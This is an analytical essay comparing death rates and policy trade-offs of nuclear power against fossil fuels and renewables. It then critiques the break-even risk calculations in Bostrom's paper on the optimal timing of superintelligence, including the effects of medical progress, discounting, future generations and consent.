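A country that closes a nuclear power station has to get electricity from another source or use less of it. Starr compared having electricity with having none. Later analysts compared nuclear power with coal, wind and solar, and the fuels that utilities burned after reactors closed, and their conclusions differ greatly.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

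Coal kills more people than nuclear power partly because the world burns so much of it, so a fair comparison must account for how much energy each source produces. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares deaths per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity that 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. It counts deaths from air pollution and accidents, including those in mining, transport and construction. It leaves out deaths from climate change and any effect of nuclear power on the spread of nuclear weapons.

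The last column of the table shows how many additional deaths would have made nuclear power as deadly as each other source. The calculation uses the roughly 96,900 terawatt-hours that reactors generated from 1965 to 2021 and the 2,747 deaths that the article attributes to them.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Extra nuclear deaths needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | 2.4 million |
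| Gas | 2.8 | 270,000 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 | 123,000 |
| Wind | 0.04 | 1,100 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | n/a |
| Solar | 0.02 | None (nuclear is already higher) |

Researchers count the two kinds of death differently. They estimate pollution deaths with a model of how much pollution a plant emits, how many people breathe it and how much it raises their risk of dying, because death certificates don't attribute deaths to power stations. The coal and gas figures come from a 2007 study of European plants, which have good filters. Our World in Data thinks the global rate for coal could be higher, at 93 to 224 deaths per terawatt-hour.

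The figures for accident deaths come from records. Those for wind and solar rely on a database of accidents between 1990 and 2013 that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. Its compilers searched only reports that were in English or had an English translation. Both industries have grown a great deal since 2013, so the figures need updating.

The nuclear figure assumes 433 deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident and 2,314 from the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, nearly all of the latter caused by the evacuation rather than radiation. The Chernobyl number is disputed because scientists disagree about whether tiny doses of radiation, received by millions of people, cause cancer. Some critics of nuclear power have put the eventual toll as high as 60,000, which would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.64. That is still less than a quarter of the rate for gas, but 16 times the rate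 for wind. Nuclear power therefore has a lower death rate than fossil fuels under either estimate, but its ranking against wind and solar depends on which Chernobyl estimate is right.

Past deaths are also a poor guide to very rare disasters. Of about 176,000 people killed by hydropower accidents since 1965, some 171,000 died when the Banqiao dam in China failed in 1975. Without that one event, hydropower would look as safe as wind. Nuclear power has had no accident on that scale, but several decades without one can't prove that it never will.

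### Inhaber, Holdren and the risks of backup power

In 1978, Herbert Inhaber, a scientific adviser to Canada's nuclear regulator, claimed that wind and solar power were far more dangerous than nuclear power. Few of its opponents wanted to return to coal, so he compared nuclear power with the sources they recommended instead. In a later paper, Inhaber, Caton and Gove wrote that a key question about the risks of any energy system is "compared to what?"

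In *Is Solar Power More Dangerous Than Nuclear?*, Inhaber added up the risks of every step in producing energy, starting with mining. If it takes Y years of labour to mine X tonnes of coal, and each year of that labour leads to Z working days lost through injury, disease or death, then each tonne accounts for YZ/X lost days. He counted a death as 6,000 lost days. Sunlight and wind are diffuse, so collecting them takes a lot of steel, glass and labour, and making the steel burns coal. He also assumed that solar and wind plants needed conventional power stations as backup, and included those stations' risks.

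D. W. O. Rogers and R. J. Templin worked for Canada's National Research Council, which coordinated the country's solar and wind research. In *Errors in a Risk Assessment of Renewable Resources* (1980), they calculated how much of the risk in Inhaber's estimates came from this backup. The table applies their percentages to Inhaber's totals, which are the upper ends of wide ranges.

| System | Days lost per megawatt-year | Share due to backup | Days lost without backup |
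|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 2,083 | Not counted | 2,083 |
| Wind | 821 | 64% | 296 |
| Solar panels | 699 | 75% | 175 |
| Solar thermal power | 611 | 86% | 86 |
| Nuclear | 10 | Not counted | 10 |

The physicist John Holdren of the University of California, Berkeley, whose work Inhaber had cited, became Inhaber's fiercest critic. Holdren's colleagues Anne and Paul Ehrlich set out his case in *The "Inhaber Report", Part 1* (1979). Holdren argued that every power station needs backup when it breaks down, but Inhaber had counted backup only against the renewable ones. The solar and wind plants in Inhaber's study also had their own storage. And the first such plants to be built would join grids that already had coal and oil stations, where they would save fuel whenever the sun shone or the wind blew. On that view, a risk calculation should credit a wind turbine with the coal it saves and leave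 out the coal that people would have burned anyway.

But backup accounts for only part of the gap, because even without it wind is about 30 times as dangerous as nuclear power on Inhaber's figures. The rest depends on his estimates of materials and labour, which were evidently wrong. Rogers and Templin found that he had overestimated the materials for a wind turbine by a factor of about 100 and the maintenance by a factor of about ten. The Ehrlichs traced part of the error to a misread table and a confusion between a turbine's annual and lifetime output. With these corrections and no backup or storage, wind fell from 822 lost days to 11, almost the same as nuclear power. Rogers and Templin doubted the corrected figure too, because they distrusted the rest of the analysis.

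*Letters/energy*, a letter printed in *Science* in May 1979, reversed Inhaber's ranking by leaving out backup power and the risks of construction. That favors renewables too much, because building turbines carries risks. The fair correction is to count construction for every source, which the Ehrlichs said Inhaber had failed to do.

Inhaber maintained his conclusion in *Relative Energy Risk*, a later paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, replying that consumers still need electricity when the wind drops. He now assumed that backup came from the ordinary national mix of power stations instead of from coal, and he showed the risk to the public with and without backup. Nuclear power and gas still had the lowest total risk. He had also used the highest published estimates for nuclear risk to avoid charges of bias. *Risky business*, an article in the magazine *Environment*,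 rejected many of his assumptions and data but described his aim as worth more research.

Whether to count backup depends on the decision. Imagine a town that uses one terawatt-hour a year. Using the modern death rates, and Inhaber's assumption that wind needs backup a quarter of the time, its options look like this:

| Supply | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| All coal | 24.6 |
| Three quarters wind, one quarter coal | 6.2 |
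| Three quarters wind, one quarter gas | 0.7 |
| Nine tenths nuclear, one tenth gas | 0.3 |

If the town already runs on coal, adding wind saves about 18 lives a year, and Holdren is right that the remaining coal deaths don't count against the turbines. Inhaber is right that a town designing its whole supply must include whatever runs on calm days, provided that it also includes backup for nuclear power. The mix based on wind then causes more than twice as many deaths as the one based on nuclear, but nearly all the deaths from the wind mix come from gas. Batteries or hydropower could replace much of that gas, so the higher death toll is due more to the choice of backup than to wind.

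### Lives saved by not burning coal

After Fukushima, climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies estimated how many more people would have died from air pollution if the world had never used nuclear power. Their 2013 paper, *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, gives an average estimate of 1.84 million. According to World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear*, an industry report on the paper, the estimate covers 1971 to 2009, and its upper end is above 7.5 million.

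The estimate that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths assumes that fossil fuels would have generated the electricity instead. Reactors produced roughly 65,000 terawatt-hours over the period studied, so the average is about 28 deaths prevented per terawatt-hour, close to the death rate for coal. If gas had been the alternative, nuclear power would have prevented only about 180,000 deaths, and compared with wind power at its modern death rate, it would have prevented almost none.

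Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues objected in the same journal that nuclear power should have been compared with energy efficiency and renewables. In a *Response to comment* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen denied presuming that nuclear power was the only major option for replacing fossil fuels. They had made no such claim, but their figure still depends on what would have happened without reactors.

For most of the period, it is reasonable to assume that the alternative to nuclear power was coal. In 1975, a country could not order wind turbines by the thousand, and solar panels cost more than a hundred times what they do now. Efficiency was a more realistic alternative than wind or solar, because people already knew how to insulate houses and build machines that used less energy. But a country could have burned even less coal by saving electricity and also keeping its reactors. Efficiency counts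 against nuclear power only if the two competed for the same money or political effort, and if a pound spent on insulation would have replaced more coal than a pound spent on reactors. That may have been true in some countries, but nobody can establish it from death rates alone.

Kharecha and Hansen estimated that nuclear power could prevent a further 420,000 deaths by the middle of the century if it replaced gas, and 7.04 million if it replaced coal. Their historical analysis is good evidence that the world was better off with its reactors than with more coal stations, but weak evidence for building new reactors in a country that would otherwise build wind and solar farms.

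### What replaced Germany's reactors

When a government closes working reactors, researchers can study what takes their place. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors in 2011, soon after the Fukushima accident, and closed the rest in stages until 2023. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data on power stations and a machine-learning model to predict how much each station would have generated if the closed reactors had kept running. They compared these predictions with actual generation, then estimated the effect of the extra pollution on deaths.

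Coal stations and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. The published paper by Jarvis and colleagues puts the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. Their 2019 working paper had estimated $12 billion a year. Their often-repeated figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year, which Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes, also predates the published version.

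Supporters of the phase-out interpret the same years differently. Lovins (2021), an energy analyst and long-standing critic of nuclear power, reports that between 2010 and 2019 Germany's annual nuclear electricity output fell by 65.6 terawatt-hours and its fossil output by 93.6, while renewable output rose by 139 and electricity consumption fell by 38. On this account, renewables and lower demand replaced both nuclear power and fossil fuels.

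The two accounts are compatible because they use different baselines. Lovins compares 2019 with 2010, whereas Jarvis and colleagues compare Germany after the closures with a Germany that kept its reactors running. Only the second comparison can measure the effect of closing them. If the reactors had stayed open and every unit they produced had replaced fossil fuel in Germany, fossil output would have fallen by about 159 terawatt-hours instead of 94. In practice, some of that reduction would have happened abroad, because Germany trades electricity with its neighbours.

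That comparison assumes Germany would have built the same wind and solar farms whether or not it closed its reactors. The assumption is plausible for the first years, since the subsidies for those farms dated from 2000. But a defender of the phase-out could reply that the anti-nuclear movement created much of the support for renewables, and that a government that kept the reactors might have built fewer turbines. Germany could also have expanded renewables and closed its coal stations before its reactors, which would have saved more lives. It is a separate question whether a route that voters would have rejected should count.

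Suppose a major accident would cost €500 billion. Closing ten reactors at a cost of €3 billion a year is then worthwhile only if they have more than a 0.6% chance of such an accident each year. The world has had two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, which implies a chance of about 0.1% a year for ten reactors, and German reactors were probably safer than Chernobyl's. If coal replaced the reactors, the closures would therefore not have been worthwhile even if an accident cost several times as much. Jarvis and colleagues likewise conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to favour the phase-out.

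Their results support keeping working reactors open until the coal stations have closed. They do not show that Germany should have built new ones, because building a reactor costs far more than keeping one open and saves no lives until the reactor is finished.

### Deaths in the cold in Japan

Japan's reactors shut down one by one after Fukushima, and by May 2012 none was running. Utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions. The increase varied with how heavily each region had relied on nuclear power. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used this variation to estimate how much less electricity people used as prices rose, and then how many more people died in very cold weather when they used less heating.

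The economists attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to higher electricity prices in 21 large cities, home to 28% of the population. If the rest of the country had been affected equally, the total would be about 4,600. They compared their figure with an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and concluded that stopping the reactors probably killed more people than the accident itself. That holds for the national figure, but the 1,280 deaths in the cities are fewer than the 2,314 that Our World in Data attributes to the accident. The economists' estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution.

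The study compares the shutdown with a Japan in which the reactors kept running and prices stayed lower. But the government had other choices. It could have kept the reactors closed and paid for heating in poor and elderly households, which might have prevented many of these deaths. It could also have inspected each reactor, improved its tsunami defences and restarted it sooner. Japan did restart some reactors under stricter rules, beginning in 2015. The study is therefore good evidence that a long shutdown without help for consumers was dangerous, but it can't show that every reactor should have stayed on in March 2011, when nobody yet knew whether others shared Fukushima's weaknesses.

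### Which route is slower today?

In the 1970s, nuclear power was the faster route away from coal and oil. France decided in 1974 to build a huge number of reactors, and by 1990 nuclear power supplied about three quarters of its electricity. Wind and solar power could not have supplied that much by then, however much France had spent.

For new plants in Europe and the United States, the order has since reversed. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took more than ten years to build and cost about $35 billion, over twice the original estimate. Construction of Flamanville 3 in France began in 2007, and the reactor first supplied power to the grid in December 2024. China often builds a reactor in five to seven years, so the delays are not inherent in the technology. The costs below are the investment bank Lazard's 2025 estimates for new American plants without subsidies.

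| New plant | Typical construction time | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | 10 to 18 years in recent Western projects | $141–220 |
| Onshore wind farm | 1 to 2 years | $37–86 |
| Solar farm | 1 to 2 years | $38–78 |
| Solar farm with batteries | 1 to 2 years | $50–131 |

These times leave out permits and the wait for a grid connection. American projects finished in 2023 had typically applied to connect about five years earlier. Even so, the energy news site Heatmap calls renewables "almost certainly the fastest way to get new electrons on the grid" in the United States.

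The delay matters far more than the difference in accident rates. A large reactor generates about eight terawatt-hours a year, which saves about 200 lives a year if it replaces coal. Wind and solar farms that deliver the same amount five years sooner would therefore save about 1,000 more lives. At the rates in the first table, choosing wind over nuclear power adds less than one accidental death per decade. Here nuclear power is both the option that risks a catastrophe and the slower one, so the usual argument for accepting such a risk to save time does not apply.

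The main reply is that a megawatt-hour at noon in July can't replace one on a windless evening in January. Batteries can carry solar power into the evening, but covering a calm week in winter would take far more of them. Mark Jacobson of Stanford University has argued that wind, water and solar power could supply all US energy by 2050. Twenty-one researchers published a critique of his analysis in 2017, and Scientific American's *Landmark 100 Percent Renewable Energy Study Flawed, Say 21 Leading Experts* concluded that countries should develop a balanced mix of clean sources.

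Nestor Sepulveda, Jesse Jenkins and colleagues (2018) modelled American grids with different mixes of power sources. They found that including clean plants that can run at any time lowered the cost of a grid with no carbon emissions by 10% to 62%. Nuclear plants are one kind, but so are geothermal plants and gas plants that capture their carbon. Batteries have become much cheaper since then, which has probably reduced the saving but not eliminated it.

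A grid may therefore need both reactors and wind and solar farms, and the two should not compete for the same role. Wind and solar farms can replace coal during the years it takes to build a reactor. A reactor ordered now would open in the late 2030s, when the grid may have little coal power left, so its supporters can't assume it would save 200 lives a year by replacing coal. They need to compare it with other ways of supplying power in a calm winter week. A reactor that is already running is a different case, because it is replacing coal or gas today and closing it would not bring the alternative any sooner.

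## What do the break-even calculations for superintelligence leave out?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from illness. Some people hope that superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, would cure nearly all disease and stop ageing. It might also kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates how much of that risk would be worth taking and how long to wait for it to fall.

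Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. On this view, human extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of people alive today, and the loss of later generations doesn't count. He leaves the analysis of those generations to future work and warns that his calculations don't support any policy on their own.

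He prefers his comparison with heart surgery to the common one with Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, but everyone alive today will die within decades if medicine doesn't improve greatly.

### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom assumes that the average person can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence. That is roughly the difference between global life expectancy, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. Launching superintelligence now raises life expectancy if

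(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

so the break-even risk is 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give 33%.

The calculation gives catastrophe a value of zero, the same as immediate death. Some readers of the paper objected that AI could lead to something worse, such as a few powerful people permanently enslaving everyone else. If a catastrophe were as bad as 1,400 years of healthy life are good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 49%.

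The 97% figure also comes from comparing launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People could instead wait until it is safer, or try to extend life without it.

### Long life without superintelligence

Suppose that medical research will provide the same 1,400 years of life in 20 years, without superintelligence and without any risk of catastrophe. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant hazard rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which gives a person a 61% chance of living long enough to benefit. Under the formula used for the heart patient, waiting then gives about 865 expected years of life. This lowers the break-even risk of launching superintelligence now from 97% to 38%.

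If the medical route has only a probability π of succeeding, the break-even risk is

p* = (1 − S/B)(1 − πe^(−hT))

Here S is 40 years, B is 1,400 years, h is the hazard rate and T is the wait. The first factor is Bostrom's 97%. The second is the chance that someone who waits never receives the treatment, because they die first or the research fails.

| Chance that the medical route succeeds | Ready in 10 years | Ready in 20 years | Ready in 40 years |
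|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 21% | 38% | 61% |
| One in two | 59% | 68% | 79% |
| One in four | 78% | 82% | 88% |
| One in ten | 90% | 91% | 94% |

The table leaves out the option of launching superintelligence after the 20 years if the medical research fails. If the medical route has a one in four chance of success and the risk from superintelligence stays the same, this fallback lowers the break-even risk of launching now from 82% to 70%. If safety research halves the risk in the meantime, the break-even risk falls to 49%.

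All of these figures are still high. On Bostrom's assumptions, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% should launch superintelligence now even if a safe medical route is certain to arrive in 20 years. Counting the medical route changes the result a lot, but it reverses the decision only if the risk is high, the wait is short, or fewer people would die during the wait than Bostrom assumes.

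### Waiting for safety research

Most proposals to delay superintelligence aim to make it safer before anyone launches it. Bostrom models this with four quantities: today's hazard rate m₀, the hazard rate m₁ after a successful launch, the risk of catastrophe p₀ if the launch happens today, and the share g of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year. After t years, the risk is

P(t) = p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g)

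and a person's life expectancy, if the launch happens then, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − P(t))/m₁

This is the formula for the heart patient's wait, with a benefit of 1/m₁, or 1,400 years, and a risk that falls over time. Life expectancy peaks where the derivative of E(t) is zero, which happens when

P(t) = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Substituting p₀e^(−rt) for P(t) and solving for t gives the best delay:

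t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

If the initial risk is 20%, safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and m₀ is 2.5%, the best delay is about eight months. That lowers the risk at launch only to 18.6%. By then, another year of research would remove about two more percentage points of risk, but ordinary deaths during that year would do about as much harm as the research would prevent.

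Bostrom gives the best delay for many combinations of risk and progress, including these:

| Risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

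Long delays are best when the initial risk is high and research makes steady but slow progress. If progress is very fast, a short delay brings most of the possible safety gains, and if it is very slow, too many people die waiting for each small improvement.

The choice of 1,400 years hardly matters here, although some readers complained that it is arbitrary and that a larger figure would always favour an immediate launch. Even if a successful launch made everyone immortal, the acceptable risk at launch in the eight-month example would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%.

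### Too many deaths during the wait

Bostrom's hazard rate of 2.5% a year matters much more, and it is inconsistent with his own count of 170,000 deaths a day. That count comes to about 62 million deaths a year, or 0.76% of a world population of about 8.2 billion, which is less than a third of the rate he uses.

The two figures differ because people's risk of dying isn't constant. Most people are young enough that their risk is very low this year and will be much higher decades from now. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year because that is the constant rate that gives an average remaining life of 40 years, but this moves many deaths from the distant future into the next few years. His formula therefore exaggerates the harm of a short delay.

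With an annual death rate of 0.76%, an initial 20% risk of catastrophe, and safety work that cuts this risk by 10% a year, the best delay is about 11 years instead of eight months. That is probably a little too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older. But with a death rate of 1% a year, the best delay is still almost nine years, by which time the risk would be about 8%.

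The medical route also becomes more attractive if fewer people die waiting for it. A constant rate of 2.5% implies that 39% of people die during a 20-year wait. If the true share were 20%, a medical route certain to arrive in 20 years would lower the break-even risk of superintelligence to about 19%, half the earlier figure.

An average also hides large differences between people. Suppose a 20-year-old has a 97% chance of living another 20 years and an 80-year-old has a 5% chance. If a medical route to the same benefit is certain to arrive in 20 years, the break-even risk of launching superintelligence now is about 2% for the 20-year-old and 94% for the 80-year-old.

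Bostrom accepts that old and sick people have more reason to want an early launch. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off would usually shorten the best delay, since people who are ill or near death have little to lose and can't wait for better odds. Concern for family may change these preferences, leading an old person to prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake or a young person to prefer an earlier one for a parent's. Bostrom expects these effects to roughly cancel out, but they may not, because the grandchild could lose many more years in a catastrophe than the grandparent could gain by avoiding an ordinary death.

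### Why longer lives change his fuller models less

If better medicine cut the death rate before anyone launched superintelligence, waiting would become safer. At a death rate of 0.5% a year, with the same initial risk and safety progress, the simple formula gives a delay of about 15.6 years, and the risk at launch falls to 3.9%.

Bostrom finds a smaller effect in his more elaborate models. In one set of calculations, the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as a superintelligence is ready to launch. People then get the medical benefit before the launch, but the best pause becomes only moderately longer. He says this is because safety research makes most of its progress early and people discount the future.

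Bostrom expects research to be most productive just after developers have built a system they could launch, because they can then test the system itself. In his scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year. The rate then falls to 5–10% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. If such a system were ready today with a 20% risk of catastrophe, he calculates that the best pause would be 1.3 years, which is when the 25% period ends. Lower mortality can't make the slower research after that more productive.

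He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should move quickly until they have a system they could launch, then pause to study it. When he lets them choose how fast to reach that stage, they often do best to speed up, because that leaves more time to work on the finished system. This result depends on the early burst of safety progress, which he assumes without measurements to support it.

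Discounting has an even larger effect. These models value each later year 3% less than the year before, even if the person is certain to live through it, so waiting reduces the value of the benefits even when nobody dies. If the death rate falls from 2.5% to 0.07%, the combined rate of mortality and discounting falls only from 5.5% to 3.1%.

Bostrom also assumes in these models that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life today. This makes waiting less attractive, because people spend longer at today's quality of life. The next table shows the risk below which launching is better than waiting, if safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. It uses Bostrom's formula for twice-as-good lives but leaves out his adjustment for people who value each extra year less than the one before.

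| Discount rate | Death rate of 2.5% a year | Death rate of 1 in 1,400 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 37% | 19% |
| 1.5% | 35% | 12% |
| 0% | 32% | 0.7% |

If people didn't discount the future, and better medicine let them expect to live for centuries, they would wait until the risk of extinction had fallen below 1%. At a discount rate of 3%, they would accept a 19% chance of extinction to enjoy better lives sooner. Better medicine has a modest effect in Bostrom's results partly because he assumes people are impatient. He reports longer waits at a discount rate of 1.5%, especially when the initial risk is high.

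Discounting can also count against superintelligence. Most of the 1,400 years are far away, so a 3% discount rate lowers the original 97% threshold to 44% if life after superintelligence is no better than today, or to 72% if it is twice as good. Citing the 97% therefore means assuming that a year of life in the 31st century is worth as much as a year of life now.

In another of Bostrom's models, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and developers test it during the pause. They launch soon if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds this works better than choosing a launch date in advance, even though the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The tests are useful only if developers are willing to delay when the results are bad.

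### How likely is the medical route?

A reader on the forum where Bostrom posted his paper objected that Bostrom never estimates the chance of greatly extending life without superintelligence. Bostrom works through eight scenarios for safety progress and several discount rates, but he covers better medicine only in a side calculation. In the critic's view, Bostrom implicitly sets the chance of such a breakthrough near zero in his main results.

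Another reader defended the paper, pointing out that the 97% comes only from the simplest model and that Bostrom does calculate what happens if the death rate falls. The critic replied that calculating the effect of a breakthrough is different from asking how likely one is.

The critic is right about the gap, because even an uncertain breakthrough matters. In the 20-year example, each ten percentage points added to the chance of a breakthrough lower the break-even risk by about six points. Bostrom himself thinks that if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence 50 years from now. People would age at the ordinary rate for five years and at a tenth of that rate for the other 45, so the whole wait would carry less than ten years' worth of today's risk.

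In the comments, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile for people alive today. He offered no numbers, but said that progress had been slow and that new treatments might be too expensive to reach most of the world. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which he saw as another reason to pause late rather than early.

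Bostrom could try a wide range of dates and probabilities for a medical breakthrough against ageing, as he does with rates of safety progress. Any numbers would be hard to defend because nobody has yet greatly slowed human ageing, but his rates of safety progress are also hard to defend.

Wood (2026), in *Removing the pressure to rush*, hypothesises that people who see no hope of defeating ageing are more willing to gamble on superintelligence, and that visible progress against ageing would make them more cautious. He wants donors to pay for an experiment that gives middle-aged mice eight treatments to repair the damage of ageing. The long-term goal is to at least double the time such mice have left to live. An earlier experiment with four treatments fell short of that goal, although the benefits of the treatments added up.

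Wood is executive director of the foundation that would run the experiment, so he has an interest in the conclusion. His evidence is that he has often heard people argue this way. He accepts that profit, prestige and competition between countries also drive the race to build AI. A survey could test the idea by telling some people about promising research on ageing and then asking everyone how much AI risk they would accept.

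Even if Wood is wrong about people's attitudes, a partial success in medicine would make waiting safer. If new treatments raised average remaining life from 40 years to 50, the break-even risk compared with never launching superintelligence would fall only from 97.1% to 96.4%. But the best delay in Bostrom's calculations, assuming 20% initial risk and 10% annual safety progress, would increase from eight months to two and a half years.

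### Preserving brains until medicine improves

An essay published online in August 2026 proposes another way to make waiting less deadly by preserving people's brains when they die. Technicians would use chemicals and low temperatures to fix the connections between neurons in place, in the hope that future doctors could restore the person. In surveys that the essay's author helped run, the median neuroscientist gave a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories, and the typical doctor gave a 25% chance that a preserved patient could ever be revived.

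If everyone who dies during the wait is well preserved and has a 25% chance of being revived for another 1,400 years, the break-even risk of superintelligence falls from 38% to 28% when compared with a medical route that is certain to arrive in 20 years. Under the same assumption, Bostrom's eight-month delay lengthens to about three years. Even unreliable preservation can matter, because the gamble on superintelligence is also dangerous.

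The argument for taking large risks with superintelligence also supports preserving people for possible revival. If 1,400 years of life are worth a 75% chance of dying in surgery, a 25% chance of revival should appeal to someone who is about to die anyway, especially since preservation endangers nobody else.

The 25% is a guess about a procedure that nobody has completed, and it applies only to well-preserved brains. Many people die suddenly or far from a suitable facility. Bostrom said in the comments that existing methods might already be good enough, but that very few people sign up and the social obstacles seem very large. If only one in a hundred people who die are preserved, preservation has a negligible effect on the world's break-even risk.

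Revival might also require superintelligence. In that case, preservation would reduce the harm of waiting for a safer launch but would not by itself be a route to long life. According to the essay, researchers working on the problem expect to decode a memory from a preserved brain within five years. Success would support one important assumption, but reviving a person would still be a long way off.

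### When the benefit is economic growth

Bostrom treats longer life as the main benefit of superintelligence, but many supporters of AI emphasise wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studies a planner who can use AI to speed up economic growth but faces the same risk of extinction each year the AI runs. According to Bostrom's summary, how long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly people come to value additional wealth less as they get richer.

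Suppose, as a simplified example, that the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, and that people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. In the first year, the risk is as bad for them as losing 6% of their consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so the AI is worth running. But as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people put more weight on survival as they get richer, so eventually they should stop running it.

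| How quickly extra wealth loses its value | When to stop | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (logarithmic utility) | After 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| Faster (relative risk aversion of 2) | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |

At a 2% annual risk, the planner should never start, because the first year would bring a loss equivalent to 12% of consumption and a gain of only 10%.

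Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces mortality, because extra years of life keep their value for rich people much better than extra consumption does. If AI doubled life expectancy and changed nothing else, the break-even risk would be 50% for anyone who valued all years equally, however rich they were.

These results depend on what people could have without AI. If the economy would grow by 2% a year anyway, the AI adds eight percentage points of growth in the first year, not ten, and the planner should stop sooner. According to Bostrom, Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model to include ordinary growth and investment in safety. If other medical research could also double life expectancy, there would be little reason to accept a 50% risk.

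### Future generations

Someone who cared only about humanity's long-term survival could use Bostrom's formula with the background risk of extinction as the hazard rate. Suppose that background risk is 0.1% a year and, as before, the risk from launching superintelligence starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year with safety progress. People should then wait about 29 years and launch when the launch risk has fallen below 1%. On Bostrom's person-affecting assumptions, they should wait eight months and accept a risk of 18.6%.

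Even a small concern for later generations makes a large difference. One forum reader considered people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. If the initial risk is 50% and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, people who care only about their own life expectancy should wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 32%, which gives them 774 years on average. Those willing to give up 10% of that, or 77 years, could wait almost 22 years, which would halve the risk to about 16%.

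The same reader compared Bostrom's gamble, accepting a 97% chance that everyone dies, with killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The massacre would be monstrous, but the two are equally good in the simple model. Anyone who cares about the future at all should think the gamble is worse, because the survivors of a massacre could have children.

Bostrom replied that 97% was only the level of risk below which a launch raises life expectancy, and was never meant as an acceptable risk. He also saw a moral difference between killing people and allowing technology to progress, and noted that a massacre would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. His reply answers the claim that the massacre and the gamble are morally identical, but doesn't explain why a decision about superintelligence should give no weight to future people.

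### Who gets to decide?

Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, an omission that Häggström considers shockingly elitist. Unlike a patient choosing surgery, the people who launch a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that they should first have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't require everyone's agreement, because he thinks that would amount to a ban.

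Häggström also doubts that most people want what Bostrom's models maximise. He expects that the average person, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would find the question absurd rather than answer 20% or even 1%. He has no survey to support this, but many people care about what happens after their death, and the models mostly count how long and how well people live.

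Majority consent has its own problems. A majority could vote to impose a deadly gamble on people who want no part of it, or to delay a cure that the old and sick need now. Younger voters would also have good reason to reject risks that older voters would accept. To be informed, voters would also need to know about the alternatives. Someone who expects to die of old age without superintelligence might vote to launch it immediately, then change their mind on learning that researchers have a 50% chance of extending life without it.

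Bostrom can reply that he never recommended an immediate launch. In the comments, he said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but it might be part of a more plausible position and was worth studying separately. Häggström finds this too convenient. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and postpone the question of future generations, especially if AI companies use the analysis to justify moving faster.

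Philosophers often study one moral view at a time, and Bostrom states his restriction clearly, even in his paper's subtitle. The larger danger is that others will quote the 97% figure without that restriction. The figure holds for someone who cares only about people alive today, values distant years as much as near ones, and must choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it.

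## Could safer forms of AI deliver the same benefits?

Most people who want to delay superintelligence would still like AI to help cure diseases, and they have proposed several safer routes. Some of these routes would replace superintelligence with less dangerous kinds of AI, while others would lead to superintelligence later, after people have reduced the risk.

### Tools that people control

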